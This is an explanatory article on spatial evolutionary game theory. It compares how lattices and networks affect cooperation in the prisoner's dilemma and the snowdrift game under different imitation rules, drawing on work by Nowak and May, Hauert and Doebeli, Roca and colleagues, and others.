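The 3 × 3 block expands along its sides when T < S + 5/3, the flat-edge condition. It also takes the four sites diagonally beyond its corners when 3 + 5S > 2T, the same condition as for the 2 × 2 block. In the snowdrift game, both conditions hold below r = 5/6, and the block grows into a full 5 × 5 square. In the prisoner's dilemma, this happens only below r = 1/7. Between r = 1/7 and r = 1/3, the block adds 12 players along its sides but none at the corners, for a total of 21.

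Hauert proposes a rule of thumb that predicts the fate of the whole population from that of an isolated 3 × 3 block. If a block of cooperators can grow among defectors, cooperation should persist. A block of defectors among cooperators can be used in the same way. The rule reduces a question about thousands of players to a few payoff comparisons, but it can mislead in several situations.

A block of cooperators can sometimes survive without growing. In the prisoner's dilemma with r between 1/3 and 1, a 3 × 3 block neither expands nor shrinks, so the final amount of cooperation depends on how many blocks form early on. If 80% of players start as cooperators, a given 3 × 3 square contains only cooperators with probability 0.8⁹, or about 13%. If 20% do, the probability is about one in two million. Hauert's simulations therefore showed the growth condition clearly when 20% of players started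 as cooperators, but static groups mostly hid it when 80% did.

A block's survival also depends on its surroundings. In the prisoner's dilemma simulations of *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, cooperation was stable once a rectangle of at least 3 × 3 cooperators formed, provided there were no defectors inside it and no stray cooperators near its edges. Under best-takes-over, stray cooperators can harm the block by raising the payoff of a defector next to it. With T = 1.7, a defector that touches three members of the block earns 5.1. If it also touches two stray cooperators on its other side, it earns 8.5, which is more than the 8 earned by the cooperator at the block's centre, so the block members next to this defector switch to defection.

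The block's growth condition is less useful for the snowdrift game, because cooperators don't need a block to start from. A lone cooperator among defectors earns 8S, and each of its neighbours earns T. The cooperator therefore spreads to all eight neighbours if 8(1 - r) > 1 + r, which means r < 7/9. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone cooperator earns -8r and disappears at once. This may explain why Hauert found that the growth condition matched the simulated outcomes mainly where S was negative.

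Randomness in the copying rule makes the rule of thumb even less reliable. A static island of cooperators survives under best-takes-over because its members never copy a neighbour that earned less than the best. Under the replicator rule, a cooperator at the island's edge may by chance compare itself with a defector that earned more, and copy it. Hauert (2003), in *2×2 games*, describes T < S + 5/3 as a rough limit for deterministic copying and adds that noise tends to shrink the range in which cooperators survive.

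### A lone defector among cooperators

Best-takes-over also limits how far defectors can spread. Suppose everyone cooperates except one player, and all players update at once. The lone defector has eight cooperating neighbours and earns 8T, which is more than 8 for any positive r. No cooperator earns more than 8, so all eight neighbours switch to defection. Players farther away don't have the defector as a neighbour, so they keep cooperating.

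The defectors now form a 3 × 3 block, and each earns much less than the first defector did because they share the same cooperators. The table gives every payoff that matters in the next round, with a snowdrift game at r = 0.4 (T = 1.4, S = 0.6) and a prisoner's dilemma at r = 0.1 (T = 1.1, S = -0.1) as examples.

| Player | Cooperating neighbours | Total payoff | Snowdrift, r = 0.4 | Prisoner's dilemma, r = 0.1 |
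|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector in the centre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defector in the middle of a side | 3 | 3T | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Defector at a corner | 5 | 5T | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Cooperator facing the middle of a side | 5 | 5 + 3S | 6.8 | 4.7 |
| Cooperator beside a corner | 6 | 6 + 2S | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| Cooperator diagonally beyond a corner | 7 | 7 + S | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Cooperator one site farther out | 8 | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

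The players now update as follows:

- A corner defector's best cooperating neighbour is the one diagonally beyond it. The defector becomes a cooperator if 7 + S > 5T, which means r < 1/2 in the snowdrift game and r < 1/3 in the prisoner's dilemma.
- A defector in the middle of a side has two corner defectors as neighbours, each with 5T. Its best cooperating neighbours earn 6 + 2S. It becomes a cooperator if 6 + 2S > 5T. In the snowdrift game this is 8 - 2r > 5 + 5r, or r < 3/7, and in the prisoner's dilemma 6 - 2r > 5 + 5r, or r < 1/7.
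- The central defector has no cooperating neighbours to copy, so it keeps defecting.
- Each surrounding cooperator has a neighbour that earns 8, so it keeps cooperating as long as 5T < 8, or r < 3/5 in both games.

If r is below 3/7 in the snowdrift game or below 1/7 in the prisoner's dilemma, the eight outer defectors return to cooperation. Only the original defector remains, and the cycle repeats for ever. On a lattice of 10,000 players, the number of cooperators alternates between 9,999 and 9,991. In a well-mixed snowdrift game with r = 0.4, a few defectors would spread until they made up 40% of the population, but on the lattice defectors earn less as soon as their neighbours copy them.

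At somewhat higher r, only the corner defectors switch back, which leaves a cross of five defectors. Each arm of the cross earns 5T and has a cooperating neighbour that earns 7 + S, so all four arms switch in the next round. The centre keeps defecting because the arms earn more than the cooperators next to the centre. The cycle now takes three rounds, and it occurs for r between 3/7 and 1/2 in the snowdrift game and between 1/7 and 1/3 in the prisoner's dilemma.

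With S = 0, Nowak finds the two-round cycle when b < 6/5 and the three-round cycle when b is between 6/5 and 7/5. In *Evolutionary games on graphs*, the block shrinks back to one site when b < 7/5, a range that covers both cycles.

When r is above these ranges but no more than 3/5, the 3 × 3 block of defectors stays the same. Once r exceeds 3/5, corner defectors earn more than 8 and the block grows to 5 × 5. All these cycles require everyone to update at once, because the eight neighbours would not switch together if players updated one at a time.

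### When both kinds of group can grow

A large square of defectors grows at its corners if T > 8/5, and cooperators push back its sides if T < S + 5/3. When both conditions hold, cooperators gain along straight borders and defectors gain at corners. Each advance changes the shape of the border, so neither strategy can take over completely and the patterns keep shifting. With self-interaction and S = 0, the corner condition becomes 5b > 9, which gives Nowak and May's lower limit of 1.8 for b.

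Without self-interaction, the range at S = 0 is the narrow one from 8/5 to 5/3, where Nowak reports that cooperators make up about 30% of the population. *Evolutionary games on graphs* reports runs on a lattice of a million sites with different starting shares of cooperators. The final share did not depend on the starting share at b = 1.65, which is inside the range, but it did at b = 1.35, where the lattice settled into a static or blinking pattern.

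Shifting patterns can also begin from a few cooperators. Nowak describes a "walker", a group of ten cooperators that moves across a field of defectors when b is between 3/2 and 5/3. If two walkers collide, they can make cooperation spread across the lattice.

In the snowdrift game, both conditions hold over a wide range of r, from 3/5 to 5/6. In the prisoner's dilemma with S = -r, they can never hold at once, because squares of defectors grow only if r > 3/5 and the edges of cooperators advance only if r < 1/3. For general payoffs, both can hold for some value of T only if S is above -1/15, or above -1/5 with self-interaction. The constant turnover that made Nowak and May's paper famous therefore depends on their choice of S = 0, where cooperators lose little or nothing to defectors. Cooperators can still survive when S is lower, but in patterns that change less.

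Best-takes-over preserves any symmetry in the starting pattern because the rule treats all directions alike. A single defector in the middle of the lattice produces a sequence of ornate figures that May compares to Persian carpets. EvoLudo, Hauert's website of interactive simulations, shows such "evolutionary kaleidoscopes" for both games. May and Hauert both consider them attractive but of little scientific importance.

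Nowak notes that a population on a finite lattice must eventually enter a repeating cycle, because the number of possible patterns is finite and each one determines the next. On a large lattice, however, this could take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

### Why cooperation changes in jumps

Every limit so far comes from comparing a cooperator that has n cooperating neighbours with a defector that has m of them. On the Moore lattice their total payoffs are n + (8 - n)S and mT. In the snowdrift game, the cooperator earns more if 8 - (8 - n)r > m(1 + r), or

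r < (8 - m)/(8 - n + m).

In the prisoner's dilemma it earns more if n - (8 - n)r > m(1 + r), or

r < (n - m)/(8 - n + m).

For a flat edge, n = 5 and m = 3, which gives 5/6 and 1/3 as before. The table lists the other comparisons.

| What happens | n | m | Snowdrift | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lone cooperator spreads | 0 | 1 | r < 7/9 | never |
| A 3 × 3 block of cooperators grows diagonally | 3 | 2 | r < 6/7 | r < 1/7 |
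| A flat edge of cooperators advances | 5 | 3 | r < 5/6 | r < 1/3 |
| Side defectors in a 3 × 3 block switch back | 6 | 5 | r < 3/7 | r < 1/7 |
| Corner defectors in a 3 × 3 block switch back | 7 | 5 | r < 1/2 | r < 1/3 |
| A 3 × 3 block of defectors cannot grow | 8 | 5 | r < 3/5 | r < 3/5 |

Both n and m are whole numbers from 0 to 8, so the formulas give only finitely many thresholds. Comparisons between two cooperators or between two defectors never change, because for r between 0 and 1 the one with more cooperating neighbours always earns more. The ranking of all possible payoffs is therefore fixed between consecutive thresholds. Best-takes-over depends only on this ranking, so a given starting pattern has the same history for every r in the interval. As r varies, the share of cooperators can change only at a threshold.

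Going through all the combinations gives at most 39 thresholds between r = 0 and r = 1 in the snowdrift game, but only three in the prisoner's dilemma: 1/7, 1/3 and 3/5. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator has a total cost of 8c whatever its neighbours do, so it earns nb - 8c, while a defector earns mb. Whether the cooperator earns more therefore depends only on whether n - m exceeds 8c/b. In the snowdrift game, a cooperator's share of the work depends on how many of its neighbours cooperate, so n and m matter separately.

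Prisoner's dilemmas at r = 0.35 and r = 0.55 therefore develop identically from the same starting pattern, although defection is much more tempting in the second. In the snowdrift game the steps are narrower and more numerous, so a graph of cooperation against r can look nearly smooth if the plotted values of r are far apart. Some thresholds may have no visible effect, because crossing one changes the outcome only if the two payoffs compared are the highest cooperator's and the highest defector's in some player's neighbourhood.

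Ties occur exactly at the thresholds, which in the snowdrift game include r = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. A simulation that varies r in steps of 0.1 therefore has possible ties at seven of its nine values between 0 and 1, and its results there may depend on the tie-breaking rule. Using values slightly above or below the thresholds would avoid this problem.

With S = 0, a cooperator with n cooperating neighbors earns n and a defector with m cooperating neighbors earns mb, so the thresholds for b are the fractions n/m. Ten of these lie between 1 and 2. Nowak lists these ten and also 9/5, but 9/5 matters only with self-interaction, because a cooperator can't otherwise earn 9.

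### Exact results

Researchers first found most of these patterns in simulations, and mathematicians have since proved some general results. *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* derives Nowak's critical values of b from the conditions under which local patterns are stable. It distinguishes between large domains of cooperators, spatial chaos and small clusters of cooperators.

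Cycles of two and three rounds also occur on networks other than the square lattice. Epperlein and Švígler (2018), in *On Arbitrarily Long Periodic Orbits of Evolutionary Games on Graphs*, studied best-takes-over with synchronous updating and average payoffs. They proved that for any prisoner's dilemma or snowdrift payoffs, and any whole number p, some network and starting pattern produce a cycle of exactly p rounds.

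They prove this by constructing such a network. Its main part is a ladder of small groups, along which cooperation spreads by one group per round. A single defector, the hub, is linked to a few players elsewhere and to every group on the ladder except the first. As cooperation spreads, the hub has more cooperators to exploit, until it earns more than any cooperator. All the cooperators linked to it then switch to defection at once, and cooperation starts to spread again from the first group.

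One of their examples has five groups of four players, with T = 1.24 and S = 0.45, which is a snowdrift game. The hub has 19 neighbours, 16 of them on the ladder. When 12 of those 16 cooperate, the hub averages 12 × 1.24/19 = 0.78, less than the 0.82 that the cooperators at the front average. When all 16 cooperate, the hub averages 1.04, and since no cooperator can average more than 1, the four groups linked to the hub revert to defection. The cycle takes five rounds. Long cycles are possible even on trees, which are networks without loops.

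The theorem shows that payoffs alone can't rule out long cycles, but it doesn't show how common they are. The networks are built to produce such cycles, and the hub has far more neighbours than other players do.

Random copying can rule out endless change. In *Convergence Analysis and Strategy Control of Evolutionary Games with Imitation Rule*, Chen and Yu (2023) considered a lattice with von Neumann neighbourhoods and joined edges. Each player picks a random neighbour and, if that neighbour earned more, copies it with some positive probability. In the prisoner's dilemma, the population stops changing after a finite time with probability 1, whatever the starting pattern. They prove the same for the snowdrift game when T > 1 + S and T > 4S, which together mean r > 3/5. Their simulations suggest that this limit is close to the true one.

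To prove this, they first show that from any pattern, some sequence of choices would make the population stop changing within a fixed number of rounds. Under random copying, each such sequence has a positive probability, so one of them must eventually occur. Players have no such choices under best-takes-over, and Nowak reports constantly shifting patterns under that rule for the same four-neighbour lattice and a prisoner's dilemma with b between 4/3 and 3/2.

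Chen and Yu also show that once the population stops changing, neighbouring cooperators and defectors must have equal payoffs. If the payoffs make such ties impossible, everyone ends up with the same strategy. Best-takes-over doesn't require equal payoffs, because a cooperator in a static block can earn less than a neighbouring defector but copy a more successful cooperator behind it.

The same difference appears on a ring, where each player has two neighbours. *On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs* (2011) proves that, under an imitation rule, cooperators and defectors can coexist indefinitely on a ring only if T = S + 1 or T = (S + 1)/2. In the snowdrift game with r between 0 and 1, they can therefore coexist only at r = 1/2. Cooperation takes over below that value, and defection takes over above it.

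Under best-takes-over, cooperators and defectors can coexist on a ring for every r between 1/2 and 1. Suppose three cooperators sit in a row with long runs of defectors on both sides. The middle cooperator earns 2, the outer ones 1 + S, and the adjacent defectors T. The defectors don't switch because T is larger than 1 + S, and the outer cooperators don't switch because they copy the middle one. This row of three plays the same role as the 3 × 3 block on the Moore lattice.

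*Evolutionary Games on Graphs and Discrete Dynamical Systems* (2014) fully characterises the patterns towards which nearby patterns evolve under deterministic rules on complete graphs, where every player is linked to every other. For other networks, a large body of theory covers weak selection, in which payoffs barely affect whom players copy, the opposite extreme from best-takes-over. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (2026) reviews the conditions under which weak selection favours cooperation.

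## Why spatial structure seemed to help cooperation in one game and hurt it in the other

On a Moore lattice, best-takes-over lets a straight edge of cooperators advance when r is below 1/3 in the prisoner's dilemma and below 5/6 in the snowdrift game. This suggests that a lattice should help cooperators in both games, and over a wider range of r in the snowdrift game. Timothy Killingback and Michael Doebeli found early support for this in *Spatial evolutionary game theory: Hawks and Doves revisited* (1996). When they placed hawks and doves on a lattice, the share of hawks was below G/C, the share expected in a well-mixed population, so the share of doves was above 1 - r.

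In 2004 Doebeli published the opposite result with Hauert. Their paper in *Nature*, *Spatial structure often inhibits the evolution of cooperation in the snowdrift game*, reported less cooperation than 1 - r over most of the range of r. Hawk-dove and snowdrift are the same game once the payoffs are on a common scale, so it was unclear whether a lattice helps or hurts cooperation in that game.

### Hauert's survey of the S-T plane

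Between these two papers, Hauert surveyed the S-T plane in 2002 and found that spatial structure had mixed effects on cooperation. The survey varied S and T from -5 to 5 in steps of 0.2, which gives 2,601 games. It covered best-takes-over, the replicator rule and proportional updating, with both neighbourhoods, synchronous and asynchronous updating, and starting shares of 20% and 80% cooperators. Each simulation had 51 × 51 players and ran for 24 rounds to settle. Hauert then averaged the share of cooperators over the next 24 rounds. Every setting had ten runs.

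With von Neumann neighbourhoods, the lattice generally produced more hawks than a well-mixed population. With Moore neighbourhoods, it favoured doves when T was roughly between 1 and 2, and hawks when T was above 2. Even in the range that favoured doves, the result depended on the starting share of doves and the copying rule. Doves did well when updating was synchronous and 80% of the population started as doves, the conditions Hauert says Killingback and Doebeli had studied.

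The survey's grid was too coarse to show where a gain turned into a loss. Along the line T = 1 + r and S = 1 - r, it included only four games between r = 0 and r = 1, at r = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. All four can produce ties on the Moore lattice, so under best-takes-over the results may also depend on the tie-breaking rule.

Hauert kept the runs short so that they would end before the size of the lattice could affect the result. A strategy needs about 25 rounds to spread across a lattice 51 sites wide. Hauert acknowledged that stopping early overestimates how common the rarer strategy is, and that random copying rules can take an extremely long time to settle near a transition.

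Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, reject this reasoning. They found that lattices of about this size need well over 1,000 rounds, and they argue that effects of size should be tested with larger lattices. The earlier example shows the problem. At r = 0.5, a defector on a straight border switches with probability 1/16 per round under the replicator rule, so the border would move about three rows in 48 rounds, compared with 48 rows under best-takes-over.

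The length of the runs may have affected at least one of Hauert's findings. In the stag hunt with random copying rules, Hauert found that the lattice helped cooperators when they started out rare and hurt them when they started out common. Roca and colleagues used runs of 10,000 rounds and found that the lattice helped cooperators at all three starting shares they tried (1/3, 1/2 and 2/3), but they did not try a share as high as Hauert's 80%.

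### The 2004 simulations

Hauert and Doebeli simulated both games on the common scale at different values of r. EvoLudo's tutorial on the paper lists square lattices with four or eight neighbours, a triangular lattice with three and a hexagonal lattice with six.

The copying rule was a form of the replicator rule, though descriptions of it differ. In their 2005 review, Doebeli and Hauert describe a player that compares itself with one random neighbour. In the tutorial, all the neighbours compete for the player's site, as under the multiple replicator rule. The difference probably matters little, because Roca and colleagues found only small quantitative changes when they swapped the two.

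In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators survived on the lattice only at low r. According to Hauert (2006), in *Spatial effects in social dilemmas*, the net benefit from mutual cooperation had to be about ten times the cost, which means r below about 0.1. Spatial structure therefore helped cooperation over a small range of r, since a well-mixed population would have no cooperators.

In the snowdrift game on a lattice, the fraction of cooperators was above 1 - r only when r was very small. It was below 1 - r at moderate r, and cooperators died out at high r, although a well-mixed population keeps some cooperators at every r below 1.

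### Compact clusters and thin branches

Hauert and Doebeli attributed the contrast to the shape of the groups that cooperators form. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators survive in large, compact clusters, where most of their partners also cooperate. In the snowdrift game, the best reply is the opposite of the neighbour's move, so cooperators spread in thin branches. These branches have a long border for their size, where defectors can exploit cooperators.

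EvoLudo shows how the shapes arise by starting each game from a broad stripe of cooperators, with r close to the value at which they die out. In both games, cooperators at first expand from the straight border. They advance unevenly, so the border becomes ragged and defectors break through. In the prisoner's dilemma, the stripe then splits into compact clusters that drift. Growing clusters often divide, and shrinking ones are likely to vanish. In the snowdrift game, the cooperators grow branches into the defectors' territory while defectors hollow out the stripe behind them. Pieces of a branch may break off, and even a single cooperator can persist.

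The payoffs on a Moore lattice explain much of this difference. Suppose one defector on a straight border becomes a cooperator, and then the defector directly in front of it does too. The cooperators now have a branch one player wide and two players long. The table gives total payoffs for a snowdrift game at r = 0.5 and a prisoner's dilemma at r = 0.1.

| Player | Cooperating neighbours | Snowdrift, r = 0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma, r = 0.1 |
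|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator at the tip of the branch | 1 | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| Defector beyond the tip | 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Defector beside the tip | 2 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Cooperator at the base of the branch | 4 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| Defector in the corner between branch and border | 5 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Border cooperator directly behind the branch | 6 | 7.0 | 5.8 |

In the snowdrift game, the cooperator at the tip of the branch earns more than the defectors beyond and beside it, so the branch can lengthen. The corner defectors earn more than any of their neighbours, so they keep defecting, and the cooperators at the base of the branch may copy them, which would cut the branch off. If only the cooperator at the tip is left, it can start to spread again, as any lone cooperator can when r is below 7/9.

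In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators do well only where they are bunched together. The cooperator at the tip of the branch earns less than every defector next to it and is likely to become a defector. The cooperators directly behind the branch earn slightly more than the corner defectors, so those defectors can switch to cooperating. Farther along the border, however, some cooperators next to a corner defector earn only 4.7 and may copy it, so defection can spread once the border is no longer straight.

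Taylor and Day (2004), in *Cooperate with thy neighbour?*, a commentary in the same issue of *Nature*, write that the clusters change from finger-like to globular when the cost c equals the benefit b, which they find "perplexing". Their prisoner's dilemma is the one that the snowdrift game becomes when c exceeds b, and they call it the "blizzard game".

The simulations don't show a change at c = b, though, because r is then 1 and cooperators on the snowdrift lattice have already died out, leaving no clusters to change shape. Raising c further increases T above 2. The compact clusters appeared in the other version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which the whole benefit goes to the partner, at values of T only slightly above 1. The two pictures in the commentary therefore show games far apart on the S-T plane.

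### The argument from continuity

Roca and colleagues object to the explanation based on cluster shape for a related reason. Nowak and May's clusters arose at S = 0, on the border between the two games. If cooperators form helpful clusters on one side of this border and unhelpful ones on the other, something must change abruptly at S = 0.

The snowdrift game changes gradually into the prisoner's dilemma as S falls, since a small change in S changes every payoff by a small amount. The outcome in a well-mixed population also changes gradually. At T = 1.5, the snowdrift mixture S/(S + T - 1) contains 17% cooperators when S = 0.1, 2% when S = 0.01, and none when S = 0, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Roca and colleagues conclude that the published results differed because the studies used different copying rules. Nowak and May, and Killingback and Doebeli, had used best-takes-over, while Hauert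 and Doebeli had used the replicator rule.

The argument rules out a sudden change at S = 0, but not a gradual change in cluster shape across the S-T plane. In the branch example, the tip earns 1 + 7S and a defector beyond it earns T, so the tip can spread outward when S is above (T - 1)/7, which is about 0.07 at T = 1.5. Under the replicator rule, the probability of spreading is zero at this value and rises in proportion to the payoff difference. Thin branches therefore begin to grow somewhat inside the snowdrift quarter, without any jump. The same copying rule could thus produce compact clusters at T = 1.1 and S = -0.1 and branches at T = 1.5 and S = 0.5.

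### Both games under both rules

To test their explanation, Roca and colleagues ran each game under each rule. They used 10,000 players on a lattice with Moore neighbourhoods, and half of the players started as cooperators. Each run lasted 10,000 rounds. Unless one strategy took over, they averaged the share of cooperators over the last 1,000 rounds. They then averaged the results of 100 runs. For the prisoner's dilemma they used Nowak and May's payoffs, with S = 0. For the snowdrift game they used S = 2 - T, the usual parameterization with T = 1 + r.

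Under best-takes-over, the lattice raised cooperation in the snowdrift game up to about T = 1.7 (r = 0.7) and lowered it beyond that. Under the replicator rule, the crossover came at about T = 1.15 (r = 0.15). Between these two values, whether the lattice helps or hurts cooperation depends on how players copy, which accounts for the conflict between the 1996 and 2004 papers.

Roca and colleagues describe the prisoner's dilemma as following the same pattern, with a lattice raising cooperation at low T and lowering it at high T. The claim about high T is imprecise. A well-mixed population has no cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma at any T, so a lattice cannot lower their number, and at high T it simply doesn't raise it.

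Setting S = 0 also makes the prisoner's dilemma look more favorable to cooperation. Under best-takes-over, a straight edge of cooperators advances for T up to 5/3 when S = 0, but only up to 4/3 when S = -r.

In their 2008 paper, Roca and colleagues avoided this dependence on a single line by covering the S-T plane from T = 0 to 2 and from S = -1 to 1 in steps of 0.05, or 1,681 games. Under the replicator rule, the lattice had almost no effect on cooperation in most of the prisoner's dilemma quarter and reduced it in the snowdrift quarter. The multiple replicator rule gave nearly the same results, and proportional updating weakened the effects of the lattice. Only best-takes-over substantially increased cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and it also did so in the snowdrift game.

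### Why the replicator rule lowers cooperation in the snowdrift game

The 2008 paper attributes the loss to the difference between the share of cooperators in the whole population, x, and the share among a player's neighbours, y, which it calls the local density. A player with eight neighbours earns 8[y + (1 - y)S] by cooperating and 8yT by defecting. These are the payoffs of a well-mixed population with y in place of x. Which strategy earns more therefore depends on the local density.

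In the snowdrift game at r = 0.4, cooperators and defectors earn the same when 60% of their neighbours cooperate. Suppose cooperators have clustered, so that six of a player's eight neighbours cooperate. A cooperator there earns 6 + 2 × 0.6 = 7.2, and a defector earns 6 × 1.4 = 8.4. Cooperators in the cluster then tend to copy defectors, and the cluster breaks up before it has grown much. The mixture is a stable equilibrium, so a local excess of cooperators shrinks back towards 60%. If players in the places where strategies change have a higher share of cooperating neighbours than the population average, then the overall share of cooperators is below 60% when those players' neighbourhoods balance at 60%.

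The stag hunt shows the opposite effect, because its mixture of cooperators and defectors is unstable. Roca and colleagues show a run with T = 0.65 and S = -0.65 that started with 50% cooperators, although cooperators in a well-mixed population would need more than 65% to take over. On the lattice, a player with six cooperating neighbours out of eight earns 6 - 2 × 0.65 = 4.7 by cooperating and 6 × 0.65 = 3.9 by defecting. Cooperation therefore spread from areas that had many cooperators by chance, until everyone cooperated. The lattice changes the result more in the stag hunt than in the snowdrift game, because stag hunt clusters keep growing once formed.

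The argument depends on whose neighbours one counts. The local density of cooperators, averaged over all players on a lattice, is always x because each cooperator is a neighbour of eight players, so it can exceed x only for some players. The players on the borders between groups are the relevant ones, since a player can change strategy only if it has a neighbour with the other strategy.

For these players, even a random arrangement puts cooperators at a disadvantage. Under the replicator rule, a switch always involves a cooperator and a defector who are neighbours. The expected change in the number of cooperators is proportional to the cooperator's payoff minus the defector's, summed over all such pairs. In each pair, the cooperator has at least one defecting neighbour and the defector at least one cooperating neighbour. If each of their other seven neighbours cooperates with probability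 x, the average payoffs are

cooperator: 7x + (8 - 7x)(1 - r)

defector: (1 + 7x)(1 + r).

The difference is 7 - 7x - 9r, which is zero at x = 1 - 9r/7. At r = 0.4, the share of cooperators would begin to fall from any random arrangement with more than 49% cooperators. In a well-mixed population, the threshold is 60%. The calculation doesn't predict the final share, because copying soon makes the arrangement less random. At very low r, the simulated share of cooperators ends above 1 - r.

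With k neighbours, the balance point is 1 - r(k + 1)/(k - 1), which approaches 1 - r as k grows. This agrees with Roca and colleagues, who found that on random networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, cooperation in the snowdrift game was lower than in a well-mixed population, and the difference shrank as the number of neighbours increased. Limiting the number of partners thus lowers cooperation somewhat even without spatial arrangement.

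### The role of clustering

On lattices, the effect doesn't weaken as the number of neighbours rises from four to eight. Under the replicator rule, lattices and random networks gave similar results with four neighbours, but with six or eight the effect was much larger on lattices. Only the lattices with six and eight neighbours have clustering.

Clustering matters because a new cooperator is linked both to the cooperator it copied and to some of that cooperator's neighbours. If many of those neighbours cooperate, the new cooperator starts out with a high local density of cooperators. In the stag hunt, an area with many cooperators can then spread. In the snowdrift game, the same links let defectors at the area's edge exploit more cooperators.

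This also helps to explain an older disagreement about the prisoner's dilemma. Cohen, Riolo and Axelrod (2001) found that random networks supported cooperation as well as lattices did, and concluded that keeping the same partners was what mattered. Ifti and colleagues (2004) found that clustering was essential. Roca and colleagues point out that the lattices in the 2001 study had four neighbours per player and therefore no clustering, while those in the 2004 study had eight.

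Under best-takes-over, clustering again makes lattices differ from random networks, but it helps cooperators in the snowdrift game. Roca and colleagues attribute this to the rule being deterministic. In the branch example, one cooperator moved ahead of the border alone. At r = 0.5, it has three cooperating neighbours and earns 5.5, while the defectors on either side have four cooperating neighbours and earn 6. Under the replicator rule, it may switch back. Under synchronous best-takes-over, all the border defectors switch together, so no cooperator is left exposed ahead of the others. Even if one did move ahead alone, it would keep cooperating because the border player behind it earns 7.

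Cooperation seems to need triangles that overlap across the whole network, so that it can spread from one to the next. A high clustering coefficient isn't enough by itself. Roca and colleagues mention networks made of tightly linked groups with only a few links between them, which have many triangles but produce outcomes similar to those on a square lattice with no clustering.

### How much of the 2004 result survives

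The difference in copying rules explains why two studies of the same game disagreed, but not why Hauert and Doebeli found a contrast between the two games in 2004, since they used the same kind of rule for both. They found that spatial structure slightly increased cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and reduced it over most of the snowdrift range. The later simulations, with 10,000 rounds per run, gave much the same result under the replicator rule.

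Doebeli and Hauert call the gain in the prisoner's dilemma a robust phenomenon, since cooperators survive where they would otherwise vanish. Roca and colleagues say that, across the whole S-T plane, it practically disappears under rules other than best-takes-over. Both statements fit a gain that occurs only for r below about 0.1. Such games may still be important in biology if helpers often give up little, but they make up a small part of the prisoner's dilemma quarter of the plane.

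The explanations for the loss of cooperation in the snowdrift game are also more similar than the dispute makes them seem. According to Hauert and Doebeli, the payoffs prevent compact clusters from forming. According to Roca and colleagues, cooperators begin to cluster, but this raises the payoffs of the surrounding defectors more than those of the cooperators, and the cluster falls apart. Both explanations depend on the advantage of doing the opposite of one's neighbours. According to the reply, this advantage does not necessarily determine the outcome when players always copy the best earner.

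Doebeli and Hauert went too far in claiming that the loss of cooperation in the snowdrift game was robust against changes in "update rules", if they meant the players' imitation rules as well as the timing of updates. Doebeli's work with Killingback had already shown that best-takes-over reverses the effect over much of the range. The claim on EvoLudo is narrower: the result holds for synchronous and asynchronous updating and for lattices of different shapes.

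### What Hauert said about the copying rule

Hauert wrote in the abstract of his 2002 survey that its conclusions appear to be "almost independent of the update rule of the lattice". By "update rule of the lattice" he meant the choice between synchronous and asynchronous updating, and he used a separate term for the rules by which players copy. Roca and colleagues misread the survey in their 2009 review when they said it had defended the view that the effect of lattices hardly depended on the update rule, and they presented their own results as refuting it.

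The survey says the opposite of what the review claims it says about those rules. The next sentence of the abstract states that more randomness in the players' rules brings the results closer to those of a well-mixed population. The discussion adds that this randomness has a far stronger influence than the timing. The criticism of the short runs is sound but separate.

By the time of the review, Hauert had also published a direct test of copying rules, in 2006. The simulations used a 100 × 100 lattice with Moore neighbourhoods and gave each run 5,000 rounds to settle. Players met in groups, usually of five, and everyone in a group shared the benefits its cooperators produced. A factor w set the value of each further contribution relative to the one before. When w is low, the first contribution matters most, and with suitable costs the game is a snowdrift game for groups.

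Hauert compared the replicator rule with two rules based on reproduction. Under the death-birth rule, a random player dies and its neighbours compete for the empty site, each with a chance of winning proportional to its payoff. Under the birth-death rule, a player reproduces with a probability proportional to its payoff, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour.

In three snowdrift-type games, half of a well-mixed population would cooperate. Under the replicator rule, the lattice reduced this share to about one third when w = 0 and left it almost unchanged when w = 0.5. When w = 0.8, cooperators took over all but a few patches. Under both reproduction rules, the lattice increased cooperation in all three games. Across the whole range of snowdrift-type games, the lattice's harm to cooperation was extensive under the replicator rule and almost absent under the death-birth rule.

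The outcome of the prisoner's dilemma also depended on the rule. In one game where cooperators die out in a well-mixed population, about a third of players on the lattice cooperated under the replicator rule, 18% under the birth-death rule and 90% under the death-birth rule.

Hauert attributes the advantage of the death-birth rule to who competes with whom. Under the other two rules, a cooperator competes with a neighbouring defector whose payoff it has helped to raise. Under the death-birth rule, the competitors surround an empty site and are usually not neighbours of each other, so a cooperator seldom helps its competitors.

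## Three imitation rules compared on lattices, small-world networks and random graphs

Tomassini and colleagues tested the hawk-dove game under three copying rules in 2006 because the 1996 and 2004 papers conflicted. They also changed the network in steps from a lattice to a random graph, which helps separate the effect of having only a few partners from the effect of having partners who are linked to each other.

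### The simulations

Each simulation had 2,500 players. The lattice was a 50 × 50 grid with Moore neighbourhoods and 10,000 links. Replacing each link with a random one at probability p = 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 gave three small-world networks with about 100, 500 and 1,000 random links, and p = 1 gave the random graph. Players had eight neighbours on average in every network.

Tomassini and colleagues ran the replicator rule, proportional updating and best-takes-over on all five networks, with both synchronous and asynchronous updating. They did 50 runs of 5,000 time steps for each setting. Each run started with a new network and a random half of the players as doves (cooperators). Starting with 10% or 90% doves made no qualitative difference in the long run.

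The published curves show the share of doves over the last ten steps, averaged over the 50 runs. Ten steps are enough if the population has settled, but best-takes-over can leave it cycling or constantly changing. For example, a single defector can start a three-round cycle, which doesn't fit evenly into ten steps. Averaging over 50 runs evens out most of this error, but the error bars then mix differences between runs with fluctuations within each run. Roca and colleagues avoided the problem by averaging over 1,000 rounds.

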